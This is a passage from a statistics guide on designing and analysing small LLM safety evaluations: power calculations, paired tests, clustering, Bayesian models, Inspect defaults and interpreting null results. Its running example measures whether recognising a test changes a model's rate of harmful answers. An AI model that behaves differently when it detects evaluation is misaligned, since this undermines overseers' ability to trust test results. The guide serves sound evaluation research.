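Published power calculations are worth checking, because an error in ω² produces an error in n. In one of Miller's examples, two models have question averages spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a correlation of 0.5 and no answer noise. Miller puts ω² at 1/9 and concludes that detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions. But each model's averages have a variance of 1/12 and their covariance is 1/24, so ω² is 1/12 + 1/12 − 2/24 = 1/12, and 727 questions would be enough. Miller's advice that new evaluations should have at least 1,000 questions is based on this example, and 1,000 is still a sensible order of magnitude for detecting differences that small.

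### What pairing gains

If the evaluator used a different set of 24 queries in each condition, the variance of the estimated effect would be 2 × (0.06 + 0.01)/24, and the minimum detectable effect would be 21 points, nearly twice the paired figure. Detecting a 5-point effect would take 440 queries in each condition, or 880 in all, instead of the 126 needed with pairing.

Pairing helps more when the same queries tend to produce harmful responses in both conditions. It reduces the variance of the estimate by twice the covariance of x_A and x_B, divided by n. In the running example the correlation between the true averages is 0.83, so the gain is large. If the queries' harmful shares with and without the cue were uncorrelated, pairing would leave the variance unchanged.

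Pairing also requires scores for each query. A reader who has only two published averages and their standard errors must treat the results as unpaired, unless the report also gives the correlation between the two sets of scores. Miller recommends publishing the correlation for this reason.

Wang has measured how much pairing and averaging help in practice, using millions of scored answers from many models. HumanEval, a test with 164 programming problems, shows the effect for a typical pair of models with about 50% accuracy:

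| Analysis | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per problem | 6 points | 12 points |
| Unpaired, averaged over many answers | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer per problem | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged over many answers | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

The last column shows the difference needed for significance. The true difference has to be about 1.4 times as large for a study to have 80% power to detect it. Either improvement alone helps only moderately, because it leaves a large source of noise. Together they make the detectable difference three to six times smaller.

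Averaging is so effective here because most of the noise that remains after pairing the scores comes from the answers. On MATH500, Wang found that the answers contributed about twice as much to the standard error as the choice of questions. The ratio was about six in a comparison of two training runs that started from the same model and were tested on the 500 software problems of SWE-bench Verified. In a paired analysis with one answer per problem, the difference between those runs was 1.7 standard errors, just short of significance. Averaging over five consecutive checkpoints raised it to 3.5.

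The ratio in the running example is about 3.2, so the assumed variances are in a realistic range for this kind of test. But all of Wang's data come from tests of whether an answer is correct, and safety signals may behave differently. In the pilot by Burnat and Davidson, one item out of 20 produced more than half of one model's harmful answers. A cue that mainly affected an item like that would have a large ω², and extra answers would help much less than they do on MATH500. The ratio also depends on the sampling settings. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, most of the noise came from the answers when the models sampled with high randomness and from the questions when they sampled with low randomness, while the total noise stayed about the same.

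An evaluator without a pilot can use Wang's rule of thumb that, with one answer per query, the variance of the paired difference is roughly p(1 − p), where p is the average score. For the running example this gives 0.16, compared with the assumed total of 0.22. The rule is much better than a guess, but the evaluator would plan for 503 queries with one answer each when she needs 691.

### The power of eight safety suites

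Detecting changes in rare behaviours requires far larger samples. Kaur calculated the power of eight widely used evaluation suites to detect a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. Power ranged from 14.9% for XSTest (250 prompts) to 59.3% for SafetyBench (2,100 prompts), and was 22.6% for AdvBench (520 prompts). To reach 80% power, an evaluation would need about 3,679 prompts for each of the two models with a one-sided test, which looks for a change in one direction only, or 4,670 with a two-sided test.

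The sample-size formula reproduces these figures. With one answer per prompt and different prompts in each arm, the variance is 0.01 × 0.99 + 0.005 × 0.995 = 0.0149. Dividing by the square of 0.005 and multiplying by 7.85, the multiplier for a two-sided test, gives 4,670. The multiplier for a one-sided test is 6.18, which gives 3,679. The power figures for the eight suites also match a one-sided test. With a two-sided test, SafetyBench would have only about 47% power.

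Kaur's calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The only thing that differs between the suites is the number of prompts. Kaur assumes the same harm rates for all of them, based on sparse published estimates, and calls these values defensible rather than authoritative.
- Prompts are independent. With ten variants per template and an intra-cluster correlation of 0.1, the design effect would be 1.9 and the one-sided requirement would rise to about 7,000 per arm.
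- All eight suites measure the same thing. In fact XSTest's 250 prompts are safe requests that test whether a model refuses too much, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test of knowledge.
- The two models' scores are unpaired. Evaluators usually give both models the same prompts, so this is pessimistic.

Pairing helps most when every prompt that draws a harmful answer from the safer model also draws one from the other. The variance is then a third of its value under the last assumption, and about 1,230 prompts would be enough for the one-sided test, still more than twice the size of AdvBench. Sampling several answers per prompt could reduce the number of prompts further, but only if the harmful answers are not concentrated in a few prompts.

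So the exact percentages are uncertain, but the general finding is not in much doubt. It applies only to rare harms. When Kaur assumed a harm rate of 8% instead of 1%, half of the suites had adequate power to detect a halving, and the formula gives a minimum of about 430 prompts per arm. A suite with too little power to compare two models can still put an upper limit on one model's harm rate, which is an easier task.

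### What reruns cannot fix

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, has reached the limit of what repeated runs can achieve. It estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. In May 2026, METR put the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that only five of the suite's 228 tasks take a human 16 hours or more, and that METR calls measurements in that range unstable.

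More reruns would do little to narrow the interval. METR runs every task six times, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The same page reports that on tasks near the time horizon of GPT-5, an earlier model, the agent succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks and failed every time on another third. Further runs of those tasks would give the same result.

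A rough calculation shows the effect. Suppose an evaluator draws five long tasks from a population with this pattern, and the remaining third are coin flips. With six runs per task, the standard error of the success rate is 19.0 points. With unlimited runs it is 18.3 points, but with ten tasks and six runs each it is 13.4. (METR fits a curve to the results from all tasks, so these figures illustrate the problem and do not reproduce its interval.)

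Claude Opus 4.6 had an even wider interval, from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*). To measure a horizon, METR needs tasks that the model can do and tasks that it can't, and this model had solved some of the hardest in the suite. METR would need harder tasks to find an upper limit on its ability.

Adding tasks narrows the intervals. METR (2026) announced in January that it had expanded its suite from 170 to 228 tasks, including an increase from 14 to 31 in tasks lasting eight hours or longer, and reported much tighter intervals for the models that were recent at the time. Even the larger suite had too few long tasks to precisely measure Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, which came after the announcement. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published a further update on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving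 rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added tasks that would take humans far longer than those in the original suite.

Measuring high reliability requires still more tasks. METR (2026), in a note by one of the researchers behind the method, estimates that finding the task length at which a model succeeds 99% of the time would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths. Fewer than 1% of them could be faulty, because otherwise even a perfect model would appear to fail too often. According to the note, pairing again makes comparisons between models slightly more precise than the separate intervals suggest, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks.

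Running the model again also doesn't reduce errors in the human completion times. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that the intervals widen by 14% when they include the uncertainty in those times. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

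### Choosing the smallest effect that matters

The formula for n needs a value of δ, which can't be chosen on statistical grounds alone because whether a difference matters depends on how people use the model. Wang illustrates this with two models that take a test of 100 true-or-false questions, one with a 60% chance of answering each question correctly and the other with a 61% chance. With enough answers per question, this difference would become statistically significant, as would a difference of 0.1 points. Yet if users took the majority verdict over many answers, both models would score 100%.

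A practical way to choose δ is to start from the decision the evaluation will inform. Suppose a company requires extra safeguards for any model with a harmful share above 25% on a deliberately difficult set of requests, and its models usually score around 20%. If recognising a test can change a model's score by 5 points, it could change whether the safeguards are required, so the evaluator needs a design that can detect a 5-point effect. If the models usually score 5%, an effect of that size would not change the decision, and a smaller study might be enough.

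The choice of δ also depends on the severity of the harm. A rise from 0.5% to 1% in answers that help someone build a weapon is half a percentage point, but it doubles the number of dangerous answers. For rare and severe harms, it is usually better to set δ as a ratio and then convert it to percentage points for the formula.

Some common shortcuts lead to a poor choice of the smallest effect that matters. One is to use the smallest effect that the available 24 queries can detect, which is 12 points. A small budget doesn't make effects below 12 points unimportant. Another is to use the effect observed in a pilot, which is a noisy estimate of the true effect and doesn't show how large an effect must be to matter.

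An evaluator can also choose the significance level and power by weighing the consequences of the two kinds of error. Kaur proposes setting the required strength of evidence according to how harmful releasing an unsafe model would be relative to a needless delay. Under the usual convention of a 5% false-positive rate and 80% power, the chance of missing a real effect is 20%, four times the chance of a false alarm. That ratio is hard to defend when the effect is a danger, though it may suit a science where avoiding false discoveries is the priority. Accepting a 10% false-positive rate in return for 90% power would make the two error rates equal and raise the number of queries needed to detect a 5-point effect only from 126 to 138.

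She should write these choices down before collecting the data. Kaur's reporting template requires evaluators to fix a minimum detectable effect in advance. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) recommends also fixing the unit of analysis and the rule for when to stop collecting data. Without a stopping rule, an evaluator can keep adding queries until the result happens to be significant.

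The study she needs may well be larger than she can run. She can then make a claim about only the fixed set of queries she tested, pool queries with other teams, or run the study as a pilot and report the estimate with its interval. She could also test a stronger cue, which should have a larger effect, but the result would then be about that cue.

### Why low power exaggerates effects

Low power causes evaluators to miss effects and makes the effects they do find look too large. In the running example, the standard error is 4.08 points, so an estimate has to reach 8.0 points to be significant (8.4 with the t distribution). If the true effect is 5 points, every significant result in the right direction overstates it by at least 60%.

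The average overstatement is larger still. If many teams ran the same 24-query study with new queries each time, their estimates would average 5 points, the true effect. About 23% of the teams would get a significant result, and those results would average about 10 points. If only the significant results appear in papers and headlines, readers will believe that the cue matters twice as much as it does. This can happen even when everyone is honest, because the significance threshold removes the smaller estimates.

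With 126 queries, the threshold falls to 3.5 points, and 80% of studies pass it. The average estimate among those studies is about 5.6 points, so the exaggeration almost disappears.

The problem can also affect later research. Suppose another team reads one of the 10-point results and plans a replication around it. The formula gives 32 queries for 80% power to detect 10 points. But the true effect is 5 points, and the replication has only 29% power to detect that. It will probably fail, and the team may conclude that the cue has no effect.

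## Analysing the data per query, per observation or with both levels

The study in the running example produced 480 scored answers and a difference of 7.5 percentage points. Three simple tests of that difference give p-values of 0.08, 0.04 and 0.009. The p-values vary because the tests compute different standard errors, even though they use the same data and estimate the same effect.

### Three tests of the same difference

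The per-query paired t-test reduces the data to the 24 per-query differences. Their average is 0.075 and their standard deviation is 0.20. The standard error of the average is therefore 0.20/√24 = 0.0408, or 4.1 points, and t = 0.075/0.0408 = 1.84. With 23 degrees of freedom (one fewer than the number of queries), p is about 0.08. The test assumes that the queries are independent and that the average difference is roughly normally distributed. It assumes nothing about how answers to the same query are related, because it uses only their average.

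The pooled two-proportion test compares 57 harmful answers out of 240 with 39 out of 240, regardless of which query each answer came from. With a variance of 0.16 for a single answer, the standard error is √(0.16/240 + 0.16/240), or 3.7 percentage points, so the difference of 7.5 points gives z = 2.05 and p = 0.04.

The fixed-query test also counts single answers, but it compares them only within their own query. The evaluator calculates the variance among the ten answers to each query in each condition, and these variances average 0.10. The standard error is √(0.10/240 + 0.10/240), or 2.9 points, so z = 2.60 and p = 0.009. She could get much the same result by randomly dividing each query's 20 answers into two groups of ten, recalculating the overall difference, and repeating this thousands of times. Only about 1% of these shuffles would produce a difference of at least 7.5 points in either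 direction.

Multiplying each squared standard error by 24 shows where the three figures come from:

| Test | 24 × squared standard error | Standard error | p-value | 95% interval | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-query | 0.020 + 0.020 = 0.040 | 4.1 points | 0.08 | −0.9 to 15.9 | Population |
| Pooled | 0.020 + 0.012 = 0.032 | 3.7 points | 0.04 | 0.3 to 14.7 | Neither |
| Fixed-query | 0.020 | 2.9 points | 0.009 | 1.8 to 13.2 | Fixed-set |

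Each total includes 0.020 for random variation in the answers. The per-query test adds another 0.020 for variation in the cue's true effect across queries, which a claim about a fixed set of queries leaves out. The pooled test instead adds 0.012 (twice the between-query variance of 0.06, divided by the ten answers per query) for differences in the queries' baselines, which pairing has already removed.

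### Why pooling can be too lenient or too strict

Pooling makes the standard error too small for the harmful share in a single condition, but in a paired comparison it can make the standard error either too small or too large. For a population claim, the pooled test is too lenient when the variance of the true effects exceeds twice the between-query variance divided by the number of answers per query, and too strict when it is smaller. In the running example, these two quantities are equal at six answers per query, so the pooled test is too strict with one answer and somewhat too lenient with ten.

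The table shows how often a pooled test with a 5% threshold would give a false positive if the cue had no effect on average. The calculation keeps the running example's other variances and uses the normal distribution.

| Variance of true effects | 1 answer per query | 10 answers | 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (same effect on every query) | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 0.02 (running example) | 2% | 8% | 45% |
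| 0.06 | 3% | 22% | 66% |

If the cue has the same effect on every query, the pooled test gives too few false positives and misses real effects more often than necessary. If the effect varies between queries, the pooled test gives more false positives as the number of answers per query grows. With 100 answers per query, the false positive rate is nearly 50%.

Pooling is too strict for a fixed-set claim in a balanced paired design whenever the baselines differ, because it counts those differences as noise. The pooled p-value of 0.04 is therefore not a compromise between the two claims, even though it lies between the other two p-values.

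### Small samples and the normal approximation

The pooled and fixed-query tests, and most formulas for error bars, rely on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent values is approximately normally distributed. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested how well intervals based on this approximation work for small evaluations. They drew 100 true success rates at random and simulated 200 sets of yes-or-no scores from each, at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). They checked coverage, the share of intervals that contained the true success rate.

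Even with 100 questions, the standard 95% interval covered the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and coverage was lower in smaller samples. The interval can also extend below 0% or above 100%, and it shrinks to a single point when every answer gets the same score. Both problems occurred in real results from a 20-question tool-use test. Bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the observed data, also had poor coverage.

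When each question had one yes-or-no answer, the Wilson interval and a Bayesian interval both did well as alternatives to the standard interval. The Wilson interval is centred further from 0% and 100% and accounts for uncertainty in the variance. For 4 harmful answers to 24 queries, the standard interval is 1.8% to 31.6%, and the Wilson interval is 6.7% to 35.9%. The Bayesian interval starts by treating every success rate as equally likely. For paired comparisons, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian model that also estimates the correlation between the two sets of scores.

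These simulations favour the Bayesian methods somewhat, because the main tests drew the true rates from the same distribution that the Bayesian analysis assumed. When the rates came from other distributions, the Bayesian intervals were often too wide in small samples, but their coverage was generally at least as good as that of the standard intervals. In paired comparisons with no true difference, the two kinds of interval had very similar coverage. The Bayesian advantage appeared mainly when the true rates were far apart, so it matters more for interval width than for a test's false-positive rate.

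*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) extended this work to samples of 15 to 100 items and to a wider range of data, including cases where nearly all disagreements between two models go the same way. For paired yes-or-no scores, the Bonett-Price interval had better worst-case coverage and controlled false positives better than the Bayesian interval from Bowyer and colleagues. No bootstrap method reached 95% coverage on such data, even with 100 items, and Arawjo advises against bootstrap intervals for samples of fewer than 100 items.

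The Bonett-Price interval is easy to calculate. Suppose the evaluator had collected only one answer per query in each condition, and five queries drew a harmful answer only with the cue and one only without it. The method adds one to each of these counts and two to the number of queries. The estimated difference becomes 6/26 − 2/26, or 15.4 points, with an interval from −5 to 36. For the p-value, Arawjo recommends McNemar's test, which uses only the six queries whose results changed between conditions. The "mid-p" version of the test, which counts only half the probability of the observed result, gives a p-value of 0.125.

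With ten answers per query, each query has an average score instead of a yes or no, so these methods no longer apply directly. The t-test is then more reasonable, because an average can take more values than a single yes or no. For numeric paired scores, Arawjo recommends the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which replaces the differences with their ranks to reduce the weight of queries with extreme differences. The paper's software package includes intervals for repeated runs, but Arawjo leaves validating them to later work.

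A t-test can still fail badly if the effect is concentrated in a few queries. If the cue changes the harmful share on one query and leaves the other 23 unchanged, t is always 1, whether the change is 10 points or 100, because the standard deviation grows in proportion to the average. This could easily happen in a safety evaluation if harmful answers are as concentrated as in Burnat and Davidson's pilot.

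### Cluster-robust standard errors and the cluster bootstrap

An analyst can also keep all 480 answers and use a cluster-robust standard error. This adds up the deviations from the average within each query before squaring them, which accounts for correlation between answers to the same query. Miller gives a paired version of the formula. For the running example, it yields a standard error of 4.0 points instead of the t-test's 4.1, because it in effect divides by 24 rather than 23. If the analyst then uses the normal distribution, p is 0.06.

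When every query has the same number of answers, the cluster-robust method with a small-sample correction and the t distribution gives exactly the same result as the per-query t-test. The method is more useful when queries have different numbers of answers, or when the analyst wants a regression with other variables, such as the topic of the query.

Without the corrections, the method gives too many false positives when there are few clusters. In a balanced paired design with normally distributed differences, its false-positive rate is about 7% with 24 clusters and 15% with five. Bowyer and colleagues also tested clustered standard errors on simulated groups of questions, and found that the confidence intervals contained the true value too rarely in small samples.

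The cluster bootstrap estimates uncertainty by resampling. The analyst draws 24 queries at random from the original 24, allowing repeats, and keeps all 20 answers to each. She recalculates the difference, repeats this thousands of times, and uses the middle 95% of the results as her interval. In the running example, the interval would be about −0.3 to 15.3, which is slightly too narrow for the same reasons as before. She should resample only the queries, because the observed averages already include the random variation in the answers. Resampling the answers within each query as well would count that variation twice and raise the standard error to about 4.8 points.

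Templates make the shortage of clusters much worse. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the coverage of cluster-bootstrap intervals on two real tests. One contains variants of school mathematics problems, and the other is SWE-bench Verified, whose software tasks come from 12 code repositories. The total number of problems stayed the same within each test while the number of sources fell:

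| Test | Sources | Problems per source | Coverage of 95% cluster-bootstrap interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (100 problems) | 50 templates | 2 | 97% |
| | 20 templates | 5 | 93% |
| | 10 templates | 10 | 85% |
| SWE-bench Verified (40 tasks) | 8 repositories | 5 | 91% |
| | 4 repositories | 10 | 82% |
| | 2 repositories | 20 | 53% |
| | 1 repository | 40 | 0% |

With a single repository, every resample is identical, so the interval has no width. But ignoring the templates was even worse, because intervals that treated the 100 problems from 10 mathematics templates as independent covered the true score only 51% of the time.

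Some corrections work better when there are few clusters. CR2 adjusts each cluster's contribution and the degrees of freedom, and the wild cluster bootstrap randomly reverses the signs of whole clusters' deviations. As Qiu points out, both still rely on the clusters in the sample, and no such method can estimate the variation between sources from only one source.

Qiu takes the intra-cluster correlation from earlier data and multiplies the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. The mathematics templates had a correlation of 0.74, so with ten problems per template the factor was 2.77. This raised the standard error from 3.4 points to 9.4, close to the measured 9.2. Coverage rose to between 93% and 98% on the tests with few sources. The correction worked less well when Qiu scored each problem by whether at least one of 16 attempts succeeded, with coverage as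 low as 76%. It will probably also work less well when an evaluator counts a query as failed if any answer is harmful.

Suppose the 24 queries in the running example came from six templates, and the per-query differences had a correlation of 0.2 within templates. The standard error would rise to 5.2 points and, with only six independent units, the multiplier would rise from 2.07 to 2.57, so the interval would run from about −6 to 21. The simplest valid analysis would be to average the differences within each template and run a t-test on the six averages.

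### Flipping signs over queries

A permutation test avoids the normal approximation. If the cue has no effect on the answers to any query, the two sets of answers to each query are interchangeable, so their difference was equally likely to have the opposite sign. The analyst therefore randomly reverses the signs of the 24 differences many times. The p-value is the share of these sign patterns that give an average at least as far from zero as the observed 7.5 points.

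For the running example, p is again about 0.08. With 24 queries there are 16.8 million sign patterns, so a computer can check them all or sample a few thousand. The test is exact for the null hypothesis that the cue has no effect on any query. If the cue's effects go in both directions and cancel on average, the test also needs the differences to be roughly symmetric around zero.

Queries with no difference contribute nothing to the test, so its limits are easy to see in advance. If only five queries differ, all in the same direction, the smallest possible p-value is 2/2⁵, or 0.0625, which is not significant at the 0.05 level. With six, it falls to 0.03. For one of Burnat and Davidson's models, 12 of the 20 items never drew a harmful answer, so at most eight could count in such a test.

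This can make the sign-flip test look weak compared with the t-test, but the t-test's p-values can be too small with such sparse data. Suppose the cue raises the harmful share by the same amount on four queries and changes nothing on the other 20. The t-test gives p = 0.04, while the sign-flip test gives 0.125. If the four changes were due to chance, they would all point in the same direction one time in eight, so the larger p-value describes the evidence better.

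The sign-flip test is a good check on the t-test at 10 to 30 queries. If the t-test is significant but the sign-flip test clearly isn't, the result probably depends on a handful of queries, and the analyst should look at them.

### Mixed-effects logistic regression

A mixed-effects logistic regression models the single answers and the differences between queries together. For query *i*, let p_i be the probability of a harmful answer and let cue be 1 when the cue is present and 0 otherwise. The model is

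log(p_i / (1 − p_i)) = α + u_i + (β + v_i) × cue

The left side is the log-odds of a harmful answer. The random intercept u_i gives each query its own baseline, and the random slope v_i lets the cue's effect vary across queries around the average effect β. Under the model, both are normally distributed, with variances estimated from the data.

A claim about the population of queries needs the random slopes. Without them, the model treats the effect as the same for every query, and its p-value will be close to the 0.009 of the fixed-query test. In the running example, a test with the fixed-query standard error would give false positives about 17% of the time for a population claim. Many analysts would describe the model as "a mixed model with queries as random effects" with or without random slopes, so readers need to check which terms it included.

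A cue that multiplies the odds of a harmful answer by 1.6 raises a harmful share of 50% to 62%, but raises 2% only to 3.2%. Some of the variation in the cue's effect, measured in percentage points, may therefore come from differences in the queries' baselines. A logistic model has the advantage that it can account for that part, while a t-test counts all of it as noise. Its disadvantage is that β is not a difference in percentage points. To report one, the analyst has to calculate predicted probabilities with and without the cue and average them over the queries.

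With 10 to 30 queries, the estimate of the slope variance is unreliable. When the observed differences happen to vary little, the software estimates this variance as zero, and the model behaves as if it had no random slopes. A rough calculation with the running example's variances suggests that this would happen in about 2% of studies with 24 queries and 12% of studies with 10. Standard software may report this as a "singular fit". Some analysts respond by deleting the slopes, but that leaves the problem in place. Even when the estimate isn't zero, the usual test of β treats it as exact, so the p-value tends to be too small.

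Arawjo notes that such models are hard to fit to small samples. In a balanced study with one comparison, the t-test loses little by using averages, and less can go wrong with it. The regression is worthwhile when some queries have many more answers than others, or when the study includes several models, topics or graders.

### Hierarchical Bayesian models

A Bayesian version of the same model adds a prior distribution for each unknown, including the slope variance, and calculates which values are plausible given the data. It averages over these values even when a slope variance of zero fits best, so the interval for the cue's effect includes the uncertainty about how much that effect varies.

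UK AISI's *HiBayES* framework combines multilevel regressions with formal comparisons between candidate statistical models. It handles data in which answers are grouped within questions, questions within topics, and several AI models take the same tests. UK AISI criticises the usual practice of running t-tests on averaged data because it ignores this structure. But when UK AISI compared two language models across several topics, the multilevel analysis gave differences similar to those from t-tests, with more detail about their size and uncertainty.

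The framework had a clearer advantage on GAIA, a test of AI agents, where agents solved some tasks every time and others never. A beta-binomial model, which allows success rates to vary more between tasks, fitted these results better than an ordinary binomial model. Safety evaluations often have the same pattern, with most queries drawing no harmful answers and a few drawing many.

A hierarchical model also gives results that a t-test cannot. In the running example, the cue's true effects have a standard deviation of about 14 points around an average of 7.5. If these effects are normally distributed, the cue lowers the harmful share on roughly 30% of queries of this kind. The model also corrects the estimates for individual queries. If a query has an observed difference of 40 points, part of that difference is probably due to chance, and the best estimate of the true effect is about 24 points.

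These benefits depend on an assumption that is hard to test with only 24 queries. The data are compatible with a variance of the per-query differences from 0.024 to 0.079, so the standard error could be between 3.2 and 5.7 points. A prior that favours small variation between queries pulls the standard error towards the low end of that range, which may make the result appear significant. With 10 to 30 queries, an analyst should try several reasonable priors for the slope variance and report whether the conclusion changes. Bowyer and colleagues found that a Bayesian model with clusters was the only method with correct coverage in their simulations of grouped questions, but that model had a suitable prior for how strongly the questions clustered.

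*Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) deals with queries that resemble each other when nobody has labelled the groups. Its model converts each prompt into a numerical representation of its meaning and groups similar prompts, treating the number of groups as unknown and assuming one success rate for all prompts in a group. The researchers applied it to four sets of attack prompts from Garak, a security-testing tool, with 25 answers per prompt from each of two small language models. They concluded that counting every prompt as independent overstated the number of independent prompts by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6.

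This correction often narrowed the intervals instead of widening them. For one model and one type of attack, the ordinary interval ran from 22% to 40%, and the corrected interval from 24% to 28%. The corrected interval is narrower because the statistical model averages the success rates of the groups in the test and does not account for the different groups that another test might contain. The narrow interval can therefore support a fixed-set claim about those groups of prompts, but not a population claim about other attacks. Giving every group equal weight also changes what the statistical model estimates, because a large group of near-duplicates counts no more than a single unusual prompt.

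### What Inspect calculates by default

Many evaluators use Inspect, UK AISI's open-source evaluation framework, so its default settings often determine the unit of analysis. Inspect calls a query a "sample" and a repeat an "epoch". Its default analysis is per query, because it averages each sample's scores over epochs first. UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics*, part of the documentation, explains that Inspect then calculates metrics such as the standard error from those averages.

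An evaluator can change this in several ways:

- Setting `stderr(cluster=...)` calculates a cluster-robust standard error, for instance by template.
- The `ci()` metric uses the t distribution, with degrees of freedom equal to the number of samples minus one, or the number of clusters minus one. It also offers a cluster bootstrap.
- The `ci_wilson()` metric gives a Wilson interval for yes-or-no scores. It suits one answer per query, but averages over ten answers are fractions, and `ci()` is the better choice for them.
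- Turning off the averaging passes every answer to the standard-error calculation separately, which makes the analysis pooled unless the evaluator also clusters by query.

The averaging applies only to an answer's main score. UK AISI's *Best Practices for Evaluations* warns against storing scores in the accompanying metadata if a metric will use them later. Inspect keeps only the first epoch's metadata, so a custom metric that reads a "harmful" label there would use one answer out of ten, with no obvious sign of an error.

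Inspect's standard error also describes one condition at a time. In the running example, it would be about 5.4 points for each condition. Combining the two as if they came from different queries gives a standard error of 7.6 points for the difference and a p-value of about 0.33, because the calculation ignores the pairing. To run the per-query test, the evaluator has to export each query's average under both conditions and compute the differences herself.

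Checking whether two intervals overlap is not a substitute for testing the difference, although UK AISI mentions it as a use of `ci()`. *Don't Pass@k* (2025), which proposes a Bayesian method for repeated answers, recommends declaring a difference only when the intervals do not overlap. For the 24 fixed queries in the running example, the 95% intervals are 12.2% to 20.3% without the cue and 19.7% to 27.8% with it. These intervals overlap, but the fixed-query test gives p = 0.009. The overlap rule is stricter than a 5% test even for unpaired data, and for a population claim it also ignores the pairing.

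### Matching the analysis to the claim and design

For most small evaluations that repeat the same queries in both conditions, the per-query t-test is the best starting point for a population claim, with the sign-flip test as a check. More complex models are useful for unbalanced or multilevel data, but they can't make up for a lack of queries. The pooled test is appropriate only when each query contributes one answer to one condition, because each observation then comes from a different query.

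| Claim | Design | Analysis | Main risk with 10 to 30 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-set | Same queries in both conditions, several answers each | Fixed-query test, or shuffling answers within each query | Readers apply the result to other queries |
| Population | Same queries in both conditions, several answers each | Paired t-test on query averages, checked with sign flips | A few queries produce the whole effect |
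| Population | Same queries in both conditions, one yes-or-no answer each | Bonett-Price interval and McNemar's mid-p test | Very low power |
| Population | Different queries in each condition, several answers each | Unpaired t-test on query averages | Differences in baselines hide the effect |
| Population | Different queries in each condition, one yes-or-no answer each | Two-proportion test, or Fisher's exact test for small counts | Very low power |
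| Population | Same queries in both conditions, several per template | t-test on template averages, or a correlation from earlier data | Too few templates |
| Population | Unequal numbers of answers, or several topics or models | Mixed-effects regression with random slopes, or a hierarchical Bayesian model | Slope variance estimated as zero, or set largely by the prior |
| Population, one condition only | Several answers per query | t interval on query averages | Skewed harmful shares |
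| Population, one condition only | One yes-or-no answer per query | Wilson interval | Queries that share a template |

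## Interpreting a null result, including a count of zero

The per-query test in the running example gave p = 0.08, a null result. This doesn't show that the cue had no effect, because a study of this size has only 23% power to detect a true effect of 5 points and would miss it about three times in four. A null result can mean that there is no effect worth worrying about or that the study was too small to find one. The p-value alone doesn't show which, but the confidence interval often does.

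### Comparing the interval with the smallest effect that matters

The evaluator set the smallest effect that matters at 5 points when she planned the study. She now checks whether the 95% interval contains zero and whether it contains effects of 5 points or more in either direction.

| 95% interval | Example | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Excludes zero | 1.8 to 13.2 | Effect found |
| Contains zero and stays between −5 and 5 | −3.0 to 4.0 | Effect of 5 points or more excluded |
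| Contains zero and extends beyond −5 or 5 | −0.9 to 15.9 | Undecided |

In the running example, the interval for the fixed-set claim is 1.8 to 13.2 points. The cue had an effect on the 24 queries in the set, but the true effect could be below 5 points. The interval for the population claim is −0.9 to 15.9, so the data are compatible with no effect and with an effect three times as large as the smallest that matters. The remaining example, −3.0 to 4.0, is the interval that 126 queries would give if the observed difference were 0.5 points.

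An interval can also exclude both zero and every effect large enough to matter, as 0.4 to 3.6 does. The evaluator should then report that the effect exists but is too small to change the decision.

With 24 queries, she had little chance of ruling out a 5-point effect. Her interval extends 8.4 points to either side of the estimate, so it would have included a 5-point effect even if the observed difference had been exactly zero. She could have calculated this before collecting any answers.

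She could accurately summarize her result as "We estimate an increase of 7.5 points (95% interval −0.9 to 15.9), so we can neither establish an effect nor rule out one of 5 points or more." "No significant difference" is also true, but many readers will take it to mean "no difference".

### Testing for equivalence

An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the claim that an effect is small. Its null hypothesis is that the cue changes the harmful share by at least 5 points, so a significant result is evidence that the change is smaller. The usual method consists of two one-sided tests, one for each direction:

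- To rule out a fall of 5 points or more, she calculates t = (7.5 + 5)/4.08 = 3.06, which gives p = 0.003.
- To rule out a rise of 5 points or more, she calculates t = (7.5 − 5)/4.08 = 0.61. The estimate is on the wrong side of the margin, and p = 0.73.

Both tests have to be significant, so the larger p-value determines the outcome. The data rule out a large fall in the harmful share but not a large rise.

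She would reach the same conclusion by checking whether the 90% interval, 0.5 to 14.5, lies between −5 and 5. The interval is 90% because each test has a 5% threshold, so the procedure in the table above, with its 95% interval, is slightly stricter. (The 90% interval excludes zero, which means that a one-sided test for a rise would have been significant. She could have relied on that test only if she had chosen it in advance.)

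Showing that an effect is small usually takes more queries than finding one. With the assumed variances and a true average effect of zero, the evaluator needs about 137 queries for an 80% chance of passing the equivalence test. If the true effect is 2 points, she needs about 275, because that effect is only 3 points from the margin. If only a rise in harm matters, she can drop the test for a fall, which leaves a non-inferiority test that needs about 99 queries when the true effect is zero.

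She also has to fix the margin before seeing the data. With a margin of 15 points, the data in the running example would pass the equivalence test, even though the best estimate is that the cue raises the harmful share by 7.5 points.

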